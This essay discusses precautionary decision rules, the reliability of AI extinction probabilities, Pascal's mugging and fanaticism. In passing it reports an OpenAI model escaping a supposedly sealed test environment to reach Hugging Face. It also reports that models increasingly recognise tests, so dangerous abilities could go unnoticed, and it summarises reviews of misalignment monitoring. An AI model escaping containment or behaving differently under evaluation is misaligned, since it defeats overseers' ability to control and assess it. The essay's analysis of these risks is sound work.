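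The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. If a cheap precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe, almost any rule will recommend it, so the case gives no reason to follow maximin when the choice is harder. Under a rival rule, minimax regret, people choose the option that limits how far they could fall short of the best available result. Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts both rules as expressing precaution, yet they can conflict. Suppose a £50 precaution would cut a possible £60 loss to £5. Maximin recommends paying, because the worst total is £55 with the precaution and £60 without it. Minimax regret recommends not paying, because paying might waste £50, while not paying could leave someone at most £5 worse off.

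Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, doubt that real decisions resemble the one Rawls imagined. Rawls could stipulate one decision-maker and two well-defined options, but climate policy has many decision-makers, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like. Ambitious measures might also drive industries abroad or help elect a government that abandons climate policy. A policy to "stop building dangerous AI" is similarly vague unless it specifies which systems it covers and how anyone would enforce it.

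### The most pessimistic expert

Maximin throws away whatever the experts know about probabilities. A rule from economics keeps their estimates without requiring anyone to decide which is right. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, study a person who has a set of probability distributions and cannot narrow it to one. (A distribution gives a probability to each possible state of the world.) Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, restate the result for a panel of experts and treat each expert as one distribution. The experts value the outcomes alike and disagree only about how likely they are. The rule then works as follows:

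1. Use each expert's probabilities to calculate the average value of each option.
2. If every expert ranks the same option highest, choose it.
3. If they disagree, give each option the lowest value that any expert assigns to it, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest.

Gilboa and colleagues show that the third step follows from two requirements and some technical conditions. *Consistency* requires the final choice to respect any ranking that all the experts agree on. *Caution* requires choosing a guaranteed result over an uncertain option unless all the experts think the uncertain option is at least as good.

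Suppose the most pessimistic expert values an uncertain option at 40 points. Every expert agrees it is better than a guaranteed 39, so under Consistency the person should choose the uncertain option. At least one expert thinks it is worse than a guaranteed 41, so under Caution the person should choose the 41. The same reasoning applies however close the guaranteed amount is to 40, so the person has to treat the option as worth exactly 40, the lowest value on the panel.

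Suppose a government must approve or reject a new technology. Approval is worth 100 points if the technology is safe and −1,000 if it causes a catastrophe, while rejection is worth 10 points either way.

| Expert | Chance of catastrophe | Average value of approval | Value of rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 98.9 | 10 |
| B | 1% | 89 | 10 |
| C | 20% | −120 | 10 |
| **Lowest value** | | **−120** | **10** |

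A and B strongly favour approval, but the rule rejects the technology because of C's estimate. Adding 97 more experts who agreed with A would not change the result, because −120 would still be the lowest value. If C lowered the estimate to 8 percent, approval would be worth 12 points to C, and the panel would be unanimous in favour. At 9 percent, approval would be worth only 1 point to C, and the rule would reject the technology again. A simple average of the three estimates is about 7 percent, which favours approval because it makes approval worth about 23 points.

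The rule is less strict than maximin, which would reject the technology even if all three experts put the danger at one in a trillion. It would also let Harsanyi's New Yorker fly to Chicago, because no credible expert thinks scheduled flights are dangerous. But it can lead to an extreme position on AI. Of the estimates collected in *If Anyone Builds It*, the rule would use Daniel Kokotajlo's 70 percent and ignore Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent.

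Bastianello and colleagues defend a rule that gives one person so much influence by arguing that there seems to be no objective way to pick the best expert. That is a good reason to listen to several experts, but it does not show that the most pessimistic should prevail. Gilboa and colleagues themselves call Caution a much more demanding assumption than Consistency, and acknowledge that many people find the resulting rule unreasonable.

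The rule can also lead a government to choose a policy it knows it will later regret. Bastianello and colleagues give an example about how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide. Experts agree on a one-in-three chance of low sensitivity, but they have no idea how to divide the other two-thirds between medium and high. The Low-or-High policy scores 10 points if sensitivity is low or high, and the Medium-or-High policy scores 10 if it is medium or high. The chance that Low-or-High scores could be as small as one in three, while Medium-or-High certainly has a two-in-three chance, so a government following the rule chooses Medium-or-High.

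Suppose that research will soon show whether sensitivity is high. If it is, both policies will succeed. If it is not, the most pessimistic expert will give Medium-or-High no chance of success, while Low-or-High will have at least one chance in three. So whatever the research shows, Low-or-High will rank at least as well under the rule, yet following the rule today means choosing Medium-or-High.

Bastianello and colleagues remove the reversal by adding imaginary experts to the panel. Each combines one real expert's view of what the research will show with another's view of what would follow from it. With these experts added, the rule selects Low-or-High from the start. The drawback is that the panel becomes even more pessimistic. One of the imaginary experts is certain that sensitivity is low, although every real expert put the chance of that at one in three.

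### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation creates risks and so does leaving things alone, so a rule against creating serious risks forbids both, along with everything in between. For example, a regulator who demands long trials of a new drug protects people from side effects, but patients whom the drug would have saved may die during the trials.

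Clarke describes a similar argument by the philosopher Neil Manson about the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The strong version of the principle would require the United States to comply, in case climate change proved disastrous, and also not to comply, in case the economic upheaval led to unrest and dictatorship. People often miss this contradiction because they apply the principle to one proposal at a time. They also tend to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and a recent disaster is much easier to picture than the side effects of a regulation.

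Comparing options avoids the contradiction, as Clarke grants for Gardiner's version of maximin. The rule about the most pessimistic expert also always gives an answer, but an extreme warning about the precaution can reverse that answer. Suppose expert A thinks that rejecting the technology carries a 15 percent chance of a pandemic that the technology would have stopped, and that the pandemic would also mean a loss of 1,000 points. By A's estimate, rejection is worth −141.5 points, which is worse than C's −120 for approval, so the rule now favors approval. If A put the chance at 10 percent, rejection would be worth −91 and the rule would favor rejection again.

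### Catastrophes only, and proportionate measures

Some defenders try to answer Sunstein's objection by appealing to the duty not to do harm, which many philosophers consider stronger than the duty to do good. On this view, a company's duty not to release a dangerous product outweighs its duty to provide a useful one. Steel replies that this does not help justify regulation. A government that bans a product is itself acting, so any harm the ban causes falls under the stronger duty.

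In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein accepts that it makes sense to spend money against a small chance of complete disaster. Steigleder and colleagues cite his later books, *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) and *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), among works that favour a precautionary principle limited to catastrophes. As they state it, when probabilities are uncertain, nobody should risk a realistic catastrophe they could avoid at relatively low cost.

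This principle fits the passenger with another flight in three hours. It gives much less guidance on precautions that are expensive or that might cause catastrophes themselves. Relaxing the limit on cost is also difficult. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proved impossibility results for two plausible formulations of the principle, which illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

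Steel's own answer is proportionality, meaning that the precaution should suit the seriousness and plausibility of the threat. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this involves two requirements. *Consistency* (different from Gilboa and colleagues' requirement) means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. *Efficiency* means that less costly precautions should be preferred.

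One version of the precautionary principle bans any activity that could credibly kill millions of people. It might require a ban on advanced AI. But if that ban could credibly kill millions by delaying cures, the principle would forbid the ban too, and so fail the consistency requirement. Its supporters could demand stronger evidence before the principle applies, or propose a milder remedy, such as releasing new systems in stages. If nobody can credibly argue that staged release would kill millions, the revised version can recommend it without contradiction. If several remedies pass, efficiency is a reason to choose the cheapest.

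The principle therefore need not forbid everything if precautions must be proportionate. Policymakers must still decide which warnings are credible, and they must now apply that test to warnings about the precaution as well as warnings about the technology.

### Who counts as a credible expert

Most defenders of the principle set a minimum level of plausibility. Hopster accepts that a worse catastrophe should require less evidence, but only once a warning has met that minimum. He thinks that fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks do not meet it, because they appear to have no credible scientific basis, and imagining a worse illness would not change this. For proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, he would first ask whether there are good grounds to fear a catastrophe. If there are, even limited evidence would be enough to hold back the technology.

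Steel points out that such a minimum is not enough to answer Sunstein, because the dangers of a precaution may also meet it. The minimum is also hard to apply when an expert gives a high probability on weak evidence. Hopster's example is a climate model that gives an 18 percent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, although the model may be inadequate. The same difficulty arises when an AI researcher gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and calls it a gut feeling. Hopster replies that the minimum can be vague and still have clear cases on either side.

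In the example of the new technology, the choice of experts determines the policy. If the government leaves C off the panel, the lowest value of approval rises from −120 to 89, and the government approves the technology under the rule. Companies that want approval therefore have a reason to discredit C, and opponents have a reason to find another expert like C. Courts face a related problem when a regulator relies on a minority of scientists.

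Gilboa and colleagues allow a decision-maker to use a narrower set of probabilities than the evidence permits, and they say that what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective. A narrower set makes the rule less extreme, but someone still has to choose it. Excluding C merely because 20 percent is far from the other estimates would let the majority decide, which the rule was meant to prevent. It would be fairer to ask C how the catastrophe would happen and what evidence supports each step, and to ask A and B for the same detail about why it would not.

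## The view that these warnings carry too little information

Expert C might only be able to guess how the catastrophe would happen, and A and B might do no better. Some sceptics believe AI experts are in this position. They reject the second premise of the plane argument, that an expert's belief in the danger should give an outsider a non-negligible credence in it. They claim that nobody has a way to find out how large the danger is, so they need not think it is small.

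The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) set out this position in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a reader would react if they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years. The reader would want to see the evidence, and the number would add nothing to it. They think people forget to ask for evidence when the forecast is about AI because probabilities usually come from a sound method and so seem authoritative.

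Narayanan and Kapoor object only to the use of these numbers in public policy. A passenger with a bad feeling can stay off a plane without explaining why, but a government that restricts the open release of AI models harms people who would have benefited, and it owes them a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But inaction also exposes people who fear the technology to risks they never agreed to bear.

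### Three routes to a probability

Most risk estimates are inductive, meaning they extrapolate from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The estimate might vary by 20 percent depending on which records the insurer uses, which is precise enough for insurance. Choosing comparable cases is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that an exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

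People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict the two main unknowns, whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A forecaster with a reliable theory can use deduction instead. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Narayanan and Kapoor think something similar works for only one threat to human survival, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact it would take to darken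 the skies and destroy agriculture worldwide.

There is no such theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI would need about as much computation as the human brain, but this is far less certain than any assumption in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

The remaining method is subjective estimation, in which forecasters report a judgement without deriving it from data or theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more. A quarter of the superforecasters, generalists with proven records in such contests, gave figures at least 100 times lower. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation. One was that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

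One reader of the essay also argued that an asteroid estimate can describe what would happen if nobody intervened, but that AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. The formula for the action threshold needs such an estimate, since it starts from the probability of the loss if nobody acts.

These are good reasons not to treat 12 percent as a measurement, but they apply equally to low figures, such as Vasco Grilo's guess of 1 in 10 million. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but set those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Price puts it on whoever wants to dismiss the danger, and better forecasting would not settle that disagreement.

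### Why nobody can score the forecasters

People trust weather forecasters whose methods they do not understand because the forecasts are usually right. Forecasters of extinction cannot earn trust this way, because nobody would be around to check a correct prediction, and skill at predicting other things may not carry over to extinction. Few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year.

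Narayanan and Kapoor add a mathematical argument about rare events. Suppose forecaster F always reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of 1 in 100. F is the better forecaster, but it would take a very long time to show it. If F and G answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the number of questions needed for a 95 percent chance that F comes out ahead is:

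- about 100 million under the logarithmic score
- about a trillion under the Brier score

The logarithmic and Brier scores are standard ways of grading forecasts. So many questions are needed because F and G differ on only about 1 question in 100, and even there the difference in score is tiny compared with the effect of luck. If *ε* is the lowest probability that G will give, here 0.01, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to 1/*ε*⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score.

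The result depends heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If all the questions were about events with a true chance below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. Larger errors are easier to detect. Someone who gave a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events would be 95 percent sure that at least one would happen. If the true chance of each were one in a million, almost certainly none would. So a scorer can catch people who exaggerate rare dangers, given a few hundred comparable questions with known answers. There are no such questions for extinction by AI, again because there is no reference class.

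Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so reporting a number near the top of a vague range is safer. But they note that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the range. Someone who thinks 1 in a million and 1 in 50 are equally likely to be right should report about 1 in 100. An expected-loss calculation uses the same average, so for that purpose the forecaster has not exaggerated.

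### Hunches and missing mechanisms

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Published figures run from "above zero" for Sam Altman to over 95 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Shendruk thinks averaging them just turns many baseless numbers into one. When a famous researcher gives a figure, the public has to trust the person because there is no method to check.

Hubinger presented his figure as a personal belief, so it may be unfair to fault it for not being a statistic. But such numbers easily change meaning as they spread. Shendruk herself turned Hubinger's "within the next decade" into "by 2030". Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15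 percent.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, wanted an explanation of how AI could cause extinction more than an estimate of the probability. After Hinton, Bengio and others signed a public statement about extinction in 2023, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful extinction risk. However, he respected several of the signatories and planned to ask people who were worried to explain how it would happen.

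A common reply is that a beginner can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison works only for someone who already accepts that AI will become that much more capable than people and will work against them, and Ng doubted much of this.

By September 2026 Coxon could point to an actual incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a test environment that was meant to be sealed and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data and AI models. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, was unimpressed that Coxon offered only this incident when asked on CNN how AI could cause extinction. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who noted that the usual safeguards against hacking were off and that the engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. The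 engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention.

Mitchell's account shows that OpenAI had poor security, not that its model was beyond anyone's control. This is only partly reassuring, because many plane crashes also involve human error and a passenger would still want to avoid them. But many steps separate one security failure from human extinction, and Coxon's answer did not describe them.

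### Whether insiders are better judges

In the plane analogy, the engineers' opinion counts because they know the aircraft. Ball thinks that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable judges of its future, and says most of their predictions have been wrong. He applies the same criticism to optimists such as Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who co-founded Google DeepMind. Hassabis has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which dismayed people who develop drugs. In his *Prospect* article, Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand, and now seem to believe it themselves.

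Narayanan and Kapoor describe how AI researchers' warnings could be biased without anyone being dishonest. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily conclude that it might do terrible harm. In the smaller AI safety community, they write, a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, argues more generally that experts share the same human biases, so counting experts is a poor substitute for evidence.

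Selection can also work in the other direction. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and someone paid to build it has reasons to believe it is safe. Nobody has shown which effect is larger. Insiders can also see unreleased models and internal test results that outsiders cannot. This helps them describe how present systems behave, but helps much less in predicting what governments and companies will do over the next ten years.

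### Who gains from the warnings

Many sceptics suspect that the warnings serve AI companies. Ng passed on Matteo Wong's argument in *The Atlantic* that talk of AI doom is a decoy that keeps regulators worrying about AI launching nuclear weapons instead of writing rules on privacy, transparency or competition, which would cost technology companies money. Shendruk notes that the AI Incident Database already lists over 1,600 cases of alleged harm or near harm, including fraud with faked videos of a prime minister. The warnings may also work as advertising, because saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is powerful. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, makes the accusation more broadly: "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something."

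It is hard to argue that everyone who gives these warnings is promoting an employer. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic, and Bengio is a university professor. Despite his criticism, Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were both sincere. Resigning removes the motive to promote an employer, although a former insider may still enjoy the attention. But resigning does not make an estimate more accurate, so sceptics can accept that the warnings are sincere and keep all their other objections.

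The companies' conduct is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a dispute between Dario Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei listed steps that he said had cost Anthropic money, including supporting a California safety law, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, the end of Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was under control, and a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

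It would be odd for the company to accept the drawbacks on Amodei's list if its warnings were pure marketing. But a company that truly feared AI, and feared less careful rivals even more, might do everything on both lists. The likelihood ratio for a company's warning is therefore low but above 1, and we can infer little from it about warnings from people like Hinton.

### Uncertainty does not make a risk small

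Even if the sceptics are right that no estimate deserves trust, it does not follow that the danger is negligible. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander used the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the inference that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. One of his examples was an alien starship approaching Earth. Few people would find the lack of data on earlier visits reassuring.

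In Narayanan and Kapoor's alien example, nobody has seen anything, while in Alexander's there is a visible ship. The dispute about AI is partly about whether existing systems are evidence of a threat in the way the ship is.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not commit the fallacy outright, since they say governments should do something about the risk and largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can have a probability. But they also tell governments not to restrict AI development, and predict that restrictions would probably increase the existential risk. A reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. Their prediction also concerns a unique event with no reference class, so it needs the same kind of justification they demand from others.

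A government that refuses to use a probability estimate still has to decide whether to impose a restriction. If the restriction would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 in 1,000, a government that considers and rejects it is acting as though the risk were lower or the restriction would not work. The sceptics' best answer is that the government may instead have rejected it because it could not justify the restriction to the people it would burden. That is a strong objection to an expensive and lasting ban, but a much weaker one to a requirement to test a model before release, which limits freedom far less.

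### Evidence from existing systems

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that forecasters were drawing on no special knowledge, evidence or models. Companies and outside evaluators have since published detailed assessments of particular systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case as a chain of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment (aims that conflict with the developers') is very unlikely. It also lists ways the case could fail. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

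METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the models was indeed low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than their training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but METR states that no conclusions were changed.

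In November, METR looked at the danger that AI will speed up AI research, this time with much more access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which Bengio chaired, reached a similar position. Its contributors judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving at some relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release.

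These findings support the sceptics about present risk, since none of the reviewers thought current models were likely to cause a catastrophe. They are less reassuring about the next decade, because the reassurance depends on the models' limited abilities and weakens as those abilities grow. The findings also do not provide a p(doom). In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the science of losing control of AI is nascent and has no settled methods. Companies report tests of alignment, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

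### Resilience without an agreed probability

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop that idea in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients will still wait years for clinical trials, so someone should work out how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

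They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, and say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A power company that can run its network by hand benefits whether its computers fail because of an AI system, a criminal or a storm, so people can see the value of resilience without agreeing on p(doom). Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, propose a resilience agenda for American critical infrastructure, where they think companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

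Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Anyone who discounts extinction warnings because they suit AI companies should apply the same scrutiny to resilience, since it is a remedy that lets those companies keep building.

Deciding how much to spend still requires some view of the danger. A government might buy backup controls for a power station just to protect against storms, but it would need a reason to think AI especially dangerous before spending much more. Resilience also helps least against the outcome that Coxon and Hubinger warned about, because people have to survive a disaster to recover from it. The reader who questioned Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but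 asked whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

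## The view that very small probabilities should be set aside

Apart from the sceptics who distrust estimates of p(doom), some critics distrust expected-loss calculations when the probability is extremely small. The action threshold, *C/(rL)*, falls towards zero as the loss *L* grows, so acting on an almost unbelievable story can seem necessary if the loss it describes is large enough.

### The mugger's offer

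Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. The number 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. Nobody would believe the stranger, but multiplying any ordinary tiny probability by 3^^^^3 still gives an unimaginable number of expected deaths.

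Yudkowsky doubted that the obvious defence, believing the stranger less as the threat gets bigger, would be enough. In one formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. An enormous number can have a very short description, so adding an arrow multiplies the deaths far more than it lowers the probability. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

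Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. An unarmed mugger offers to repay Pascal many times over if he hands over his wallet. Pascal sensibly replies that the more the mugger promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep *any* promise, however generous. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. With that probability fixed, the mugger can make the offer attractive by promising enough. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 happy days against a loss of one, and he hands over his wallet.

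A society that reasoned like Pascal would neglect ordinary dangers, including AI. If a stranger threatened to kill 10³⁰ people and had a 1-in-10-quadrillion chance of telling the truth, the expected loss would be 100 trillion lives. A 5 percent chance of human extinction has an expected loss of 400 million, so the society would put the stranger's demand first until someone else made a bigger threat.

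*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) describes a solution proposed by the economist Robin Hanson. It holds that very few people could decide the fate of a vast number of others, so the probability of being one of them should shrink as the number of people at stake grows. This cancels the effect of making the threat bigger. The drawback is that if the threat were real, no evidence a person could take in would be enough to show it.

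### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

A simpler remedy is to ignore the stranger. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, which philosophers now call *Nicolausian discounting*. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends doing this no matter how much is at stake. He objects that maximising expected value will, in some situations, very probably leave people poor and close to death for no benefit. He also argues that gambles with a tiny chance of success yield their average return only over a huge number of attempts, and people live only once.

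The right cutoff is hard to determine. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, because mortality tables gave a healthy man of 56 about that chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and such a man does not worry about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* objects that people may ignore a risk without being right to do so. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has suggested a cutoff of about 1 in a billion, based on how uncertain people are about how much good the world contains that their choices don't affect. His argument permits people to ignore smaller chances but does not require them to. Buffon's cutoff would have people ignore a warning of a 1-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, while under Tarsney's the warning could still weigh heavily in their decisions.

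Whether a risk falls below a cutoff also depends on how someone divides it up. Gregory Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, roughly estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Buffon would ignore that chance, but someone who crossed one road a day this way for 50 years would have about a 14 percent chance of being hurt. Similarly, regulators who ignored the tiny chance of a crash on each flight would ignore every crash.

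Sometimes every possible outcome has a probability below the cutoff. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of these orders must occur. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a fix called tail discounting but do not endorse it. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the card problem because most orders lie between the two ends. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of discounting, including this one, either produces fanatical verdicts or leads people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Letting the cutoff vary with the situation does not avoid the problem.

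People who ignore improbable states of the world will also not care whether a small risk becomes much smaller, or whether the disaster they are risking becomes much worse, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. A government that ignored probabilities below 1 in a million would do more to prevent one death with a probability just above that cutoff than to prevent human extinction with a probability just below it.

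### The case for accepting long shots

Some philosophers would rather accept the strange conclusion. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes a choice between two charities. One will certainly save a thousand happy lives. The other funds research with a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, or a billion lives on average. *Fanaticism* is the view that a large enough prize always makes the long shot better, however small its probability and however good the certain alternative.

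Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast enough outcome can matter more than a certain but modest one, has worse consequences than accepting it. Part of the argument is that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities, so the feeling that a small risk doesn't matter is weak evidence that it doesn't. Many respondents in one study thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would not pay anything to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson thinks the point that people live only once has some force when they gamble with their own lives, but less when they are trying to improve the world, because many people are making such gambles and some of them will succeed.

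Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to refuse every gamble with a tiny chance of success. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap seems worth taking, but after 50,000 of them the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1-in-10²¹ chance of working, and its owner almost certainly dies that night.

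They prove that any theory for comparing such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the final ticket, or one like it.
- A *timid* theory says that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

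Nicolausian discounting is timid, because a tiny drop in probability at the cutoff can make an enormous prize worthless. The same problem arises with losses, which matter more here. A timid theory can favor risking a far worse disaster to avoid a slightly higher probability of a milder one.

The most natural defence of timidity is that value has an upper limit, so once a life or a world is good enough, improvements add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find this hard to believe about suffering, since each further year of a bad life does not seem less bad than the one before. A limit would also make decisions depend on irrelevant facts. How close the world is to its limit depends on everything good that has ever happened, so whether to take a gamble today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson thinks this dependence is more absurd than fanaticism, and defends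 the argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

A government can avoid much of this problem by counting only people who are alive now. At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people are a loss of $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion precaution that removed the whole risk would then be worth its cost if the probability of extinction were above 1 in 80 million, and no extinction scenario could lower that threshold. If the government also counted 10²⁷ future lives at the same value, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 10²⁵. Warnings about AI therefore come closest to Pascal's mugging when they rely on the value of vast numbers of future lives.

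### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that something similar could happen in climate economics without a mugger. His *dismal theorem* says that under certain conditions there is no limit to how much people should give up now to secure a little more consumption in a possibly disastrous future. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Economists do not know how widely future outcomes could vary, and have limited data from which to estimate it.
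2. Allowing for this uncertainty produces a *fat-tailed* distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse.
3. As people get poorer, a little extra consumption becomes more valuable to them, without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
4. If that value rises faster than the probability falls, the average has no upper limit.

Suppose that each halving of people's income is half as likely as the one before, but makes an extra pound four times as valuable. Each halving then adds twice as much as the previous one to the average value of an extra pound, so that average grows without limit. In a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the probabilities eventually fall so fast that the average stays finite.

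William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If each halving of income in the example were only one-eighth as likely as the one before, it would add half as much, and the total would be finite. Nordhaus also objected that the second condition implies people would pay almost anything to remove even an infinitesimal chance of losing all consumption, which is not how people behave.

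Weitzman recognised that placing a finite value on survival would remove the infinity, but the answer would then depend heavily on that value and on the shape of the tail, which are both hard to estimate. His theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the worst outcomes, though it does not show that any particular precaution is worth an unlimited price.

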